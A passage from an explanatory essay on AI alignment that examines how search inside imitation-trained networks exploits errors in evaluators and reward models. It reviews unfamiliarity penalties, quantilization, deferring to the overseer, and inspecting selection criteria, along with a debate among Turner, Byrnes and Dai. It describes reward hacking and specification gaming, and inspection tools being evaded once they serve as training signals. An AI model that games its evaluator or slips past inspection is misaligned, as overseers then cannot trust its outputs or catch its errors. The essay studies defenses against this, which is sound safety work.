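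| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty did more than prevent the decline. It also raised the highest accuracy reached at any number of candidates from 79.3 to 82.6 percent. The predictor was trained only on GSM8K questions but also helped on the other two sets. On those sets, though, the search worked best when it chose the most familiar answer without using the reward model.

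Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. A short, correct answer to another question rose from 976th to first. The wrong answer also lacked the required format for the final number, which would make it unfamiliar even if its arithmetic were right.

Larger predictors matched the reward model's layer more closely but gave lower accuracy, probably because they also predicted unusual answers well. Predicting the output of a random network instead of that layer worked much less well (74.9 percent against 81.0 at the same penalty strength), which suggests that the penalty depends on features the reward model uses.

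Yu and colleagues prefer this method to repairing the reward model, because developers can collect examples of good answers but can't list every way to earn an undeserved score. However, the method doesn't protect against errors on familiar candidates, and it can reject a good candidate merely because it is new. The second problem is fairly minor for an imitator, since the overseer rarely gives unfamiliar answers.

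### Quantilization

In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed a rule that limits the damage from evaluator errors without identifying them. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. If the trusted distribution is the overseer's actions and q = 0.1, it imitates the best-scoring tenth of those actions.

A quantilizer can make any action at most 1/q times as likely. If the dispatcher takes a bad lane once in 10,000 deliveries, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes it at most once in 100. It never takes a lane that the dispatcher would never take. Similarly, best-of-n can't make any answer more than n times as likely. But with q = 0.01, a quantilizer's choices average the 99.5th percentile by score, while the best of 100 averages the 99th.

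Carey (2019) restates Taylor's guarantee in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* If the evaluator never underrates an action and overrates the demonstrated actions by k on average, a quantilizer's expected true performance is at least its expected score minus k/q. For example, if the evaluator makes the dispatcher's usual routes look 0.1 minutes too fast on average, the routes chosen with q = 0.1 look at most one minute too fast on average, and those chosen with q = 0.01 at most ten minutes. Taylor also proved that no other rule has a better worst-case guarantee if nothing more is known about the errors.

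The guarantee fails if the evaluator can underrate good actions without limit. For example, the dispatcher might choose slower roads to avoid a school, and a quantilizer that keeps only the fastest tenth of routes would lose this benefit. Carey shows that when underrating is unlimited, plain imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee.

Carey tested quantilizers in three games with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, although the real aim was to travel far without falling. In all three games, the quantilizers did better on the real aim than agents trained to maximize the flawed score. Compared with plain imitation, they did substantially better only in the hopping game, with q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only one of the three to which Taylor's guarantee applied. The quantilizers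 were networks trained on the top-scoring demonstrations, so they only approximated quantilization.

Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted distribution would come from. An imitator is an obvious source, and *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model. But the evaluator overrates answers that exploit its errors, so selecting the outputs it scores highest can increase their share. If leakage has already put such answers into 1 percent of the imitator's outputs, they can make up 10 percent of the top tenth and all of the top hundredth.

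Demski and Garrabrant also describe q as risky to adjust, since lowering it seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. Repeated selection has the same effect as lowering q. If each round of amplification and distillation uses q = 0.1, an answer can become 1,000 times as likely after three rounds. A route of 20 turns, each chosen from the better half of the options, can be about a million times as likely as it was under the dispatcher. In a discussion at Forethought, a research group, one contributor says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

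Applying the rule, soft selection, or a penalty for unfamiliarity to an imitator's finished answers does not change any search inside the imitator. A developer could still treat an unfamiliar final answer as a warning.

### Training on the cases that matter

Training can correct a search inside the network even if nobody has located it, because the error signal passes back through the whole network. But training needs examples in which the evaluator's mistakes change the output, and these are difficult to provide.

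A developer who knows where the search is can use it to produce examples of the evaluator's errors. The module searches, the overseer marks the bad winners, and training lowers their scores. With ten candidates per search and a flaw in one candidate per thousand, 10,000 searches produce about 100 bad winners. That may be plenty if all the flaws come from one wrong rule about lanes. If the flaws are unrelated, each correction fixes little beyond its own case. Varying the number of candidates during training, as Gladstone and colleagues varied the number of steps, exposes errors that a fixed search would miss, but not those that appear only in searches stronger than any used in training.

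An imitator can also reach situations that the overseer's examples don't cover. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* reviews work on this problem. If an imitator errs on a fraction ε of actions in the demonstrator's situations, its error rate can reach T²ε when it chooses a sequence of T actions itself. For a 20-turn route and ε = 0.001, that is 40 percent. Ross and Bagnell's 2010 method also trains the imitator on situations it reaches itself. This lowers the limit to Tε, or 2 percent, if the imitator can usually recover from a mistake.

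Developers can save the overseer's time by choosing which questions to ask. In the earlier example, the dispatcher would have to label about 1,000 random requests to find one where the module picks a route because of a dangerous evaluator error. Among hard requests where the planner and a direct guess disagree, about one in 50 is such a case. Disagreement is therefore useful for picking training examples, though it is too weak a signal for deciding when the host network should overrule the planner.

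A developer can compare the planner with a guess only if both are readable. If the search is hidden, the developer can instead compare two imitation-trained networks of different designs or sizes, or compare a looped network's answers after different numbers of loops. Neither method reveals an error that appears in both of the answers being compared.

### Asking the overseer when plausible models disagree

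Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed the imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* to ask for help during use. It starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights whenever it sees the demonstrator act. At each step it does the following:

1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it.
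2. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns.
3. It chooses actions with these probabilities and uses whatever probability is left over to ask the demonstrator to act.

Suppose the three kept models give the main road to the farm probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20, and the lane 0.05, 0.10 and 0.80. The imitator takes the main road with probability 0.20 and the lane with probability 0.05, and asks the dispatcher with the remaining probability of 0.75. If even one plausible model gives the lane a low probability, the imitator is unlikely to choose it without asking.

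If the true model has prior weight w, it stays among the kept models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. While it does, the imitator never takes an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. This limit also covers errors from a search hidden inside one of the models, because the method uses only the models' predictions.

The method's proven limits are very loose. If A is the number of possible actions, the sum over all time of the cubed probability of asking is at most Aα⁻³(24/w + 12). Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the method on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants, with about half a million possible models and α = 10⁻¹⁴. If all the models start with equal weight, the limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. In the test, the imitator asked about 487 times in 32,768 steps, including for about 4 percent of the recommendations, and no simulated client left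 because of bad recommendations.

The limit on harmful events is just as loose. In the same example, it constrains an event in a single step only if the demonstrator's chance of causing it is below e^(−6 × 10¹⁶), so it gives no useful number for the farm lane.

The number of questions can also be very large. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, which presents the same work, Christiano describes a case with N models and N decisions. Each wrong model predicts correctly until a different decision, so the plausible models disagree on every decision and the imitator has to ask about all N. A coauthor of the paper agreed that this could happen but thought it unrealistic, because most wrong models would make ordinary mistakes early and be ruled out.

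Another participant proposed a rule that needs fewer questions when choosing between two answers. It assumes that dangerous models have a total prior weight of at most ε and that the true model has at least δ. The system asks only if the remaining weights behind the two answers differ by ε or less and neither is zero, because otherwise the dangerous models can't have decided the result. The number of questions is roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ, which is about 1,000 if ε is 1 percent and δ is one in 100,000. Christiano thought ε/δ might well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would make the rule useless.

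He also noted that training a neural network resembles finding the single best-fitting model, while this method has to run many models. A developer could approximate the method with a handful of separately trained networks. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* cites a 2019 experiment by Menda and colleagues, in which an imitator was more robust when it deferred to the demonstrator whenever its networks disagreed. But networks trained on the same roads may share the error about lanes, as copies of one imitator do, and then never defer to the demonstrator. The guarantee excludes this case by assuming that the true dispatcher is on the list of models, which no practical group of networks ensures.

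### Reading the selection criterion

An investigator who could identify what a planning module selects for could detect an error in its objective before it produced a bad route. The investigator would have to find the candidate routes inside the network and the quantity that decides between them, then change that quantity for one candidate and check that the choice changes as predicted. Finally, they would have to compare the measured criterion with the overseer's judgment on unfamiliar requests, since the two may agree on all familiar ones.

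Taufeeque and colleagues completed most of these steps in the Sokoban network, although they did not find a score attached to each plan. In a route network, an investigator might raise the stored speed of one road and see whether the module switches to that road. If the stored speeds of all unrecorded lanes depended on the same few weights, changing those weights could correct every speed at once. Nobody has identified the criterion of a planning module in a language model, so for now this remedy is available only in small networks.

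An inspection tool, whether learned or hand-built, can make errors. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from FAR AI, argues that such a tool is more likely to be exploited if its output serves as a training signal. Suppose half of all trained networks have a harmful criterion and a tool detects nine in ten of them, with no false alarms. About 9 percent of the networks that pass are still harmful. If developers instead train a network to satisfy the tool, training may find harmful criteria that the tool can't detect, and the 9 percent figure no longer applies.

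### Would a capable network protect itself?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that much of the worry about exploited evaluators comes from assuming a strange kind of mind, one that aims for a high rating. He contrasts two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One wants to do whatever she would rate as hard work, so a plan that fools her is as good to him as real work, and he has a reason to look for one. The other child wants to work hard. He may misjudge some plans when he compares them, but he has no reason to look for plans that fool his own judgment, because they would not get the work done.

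Turner distinguishes having an evaluator from wanting high evaluations. A person with a free afternoon might think of three plans and pick the one that sounds most fun. That person uses an evaluator but is not trying to find the conceivable plan that would produce the strongest feeling of anticipated fun.

Turner adds that a capable agent can think about how it plans. If it wants diamonds and knows about the optimizer's curse, it can predict that searching every possible plan for the highest estimate will turn up a mistaken estimate and few diamonds. It will choose another method to get more diamonds, just as it chooses good mines. The agent he sketches starts with an empty plan, considers five changes at a time and adopts one that looks like an improvement. He accepts that this agent will sometimes choose badly because an estimate is too high, but he expects these ordinary mistakes to be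 much milder than those of an exhaustive search.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied that these objections apply to simple, fixed evaluators facing an enormous range of plans. An evaluator that combines a billion learned patterns could lose some of them and still work well. He also argued that what counts as an error depends on whose standard is used. Suppose a programmer wants diamonds and the AI has learned a slightly different concept of a diamond. When the AI makes something that fits only its own concept, the programmer sees an exploited loophole, while the AI sees a clever way to make many diamonds. An agent that guards against what it considers errors has no reason to avoid this one. Turner later said that his unclear writing had caused part of the disagreement and that he was not objecting to evaluators as such.

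Wei Dai doubted that limiting the search would be enough, because people consider only a few plans at a time and still fall for scams, cults and destructive ideologies. Turner answered that in most such cases other people had worked to make the bad idea attractive. Dai thought that many of these ideologies came from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions, and Turner moved somewhat toward his view. Dai also argued that an AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as the society does, and so might encounter as many dangerous ideas. He also worried that a system that avoids strong search would lose to one that uses it. Turner disagreed, arguing that a strong search spends effort both finding flaws in its evaluator and defending against them.

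Turner's distinction is sound, but leakage can occur without an agent that wants high evaluations. The route module isn't such an agent, yet it finds the lane by searching a few dozen routes. His argument about self-awareness applies better to a more capable imitator. If the dispatcher distrusts unusually fast routes, a network that has learned this habit might recheck a 9-minute estimate for an unrecorded road.

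A second look at the plan may help if the network can detect that it has little data about lanes. But if it confidently predicts that vans do 80 km/h there, checking the plan against the same prediction confirms the mistake. This is a simpler case of Byrnes's point, because the module rates the lane as a good route even though the dispatcher would call it an error.

Imitation training supplies the dispatcher's standard from outside, but only through the loss, which pushes the network to correct an evaluator error when that error changes the probability of an answer in the training data. Even if the network can learn general caution about its own estimates, doing so may barely lower the loss, as with the filter for bad routes. Once the network gives the right answers for the farm deliveries it has seen, the loss is equally low whether it has learned to distrust unrecorded roads or has only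 memorized those farms.
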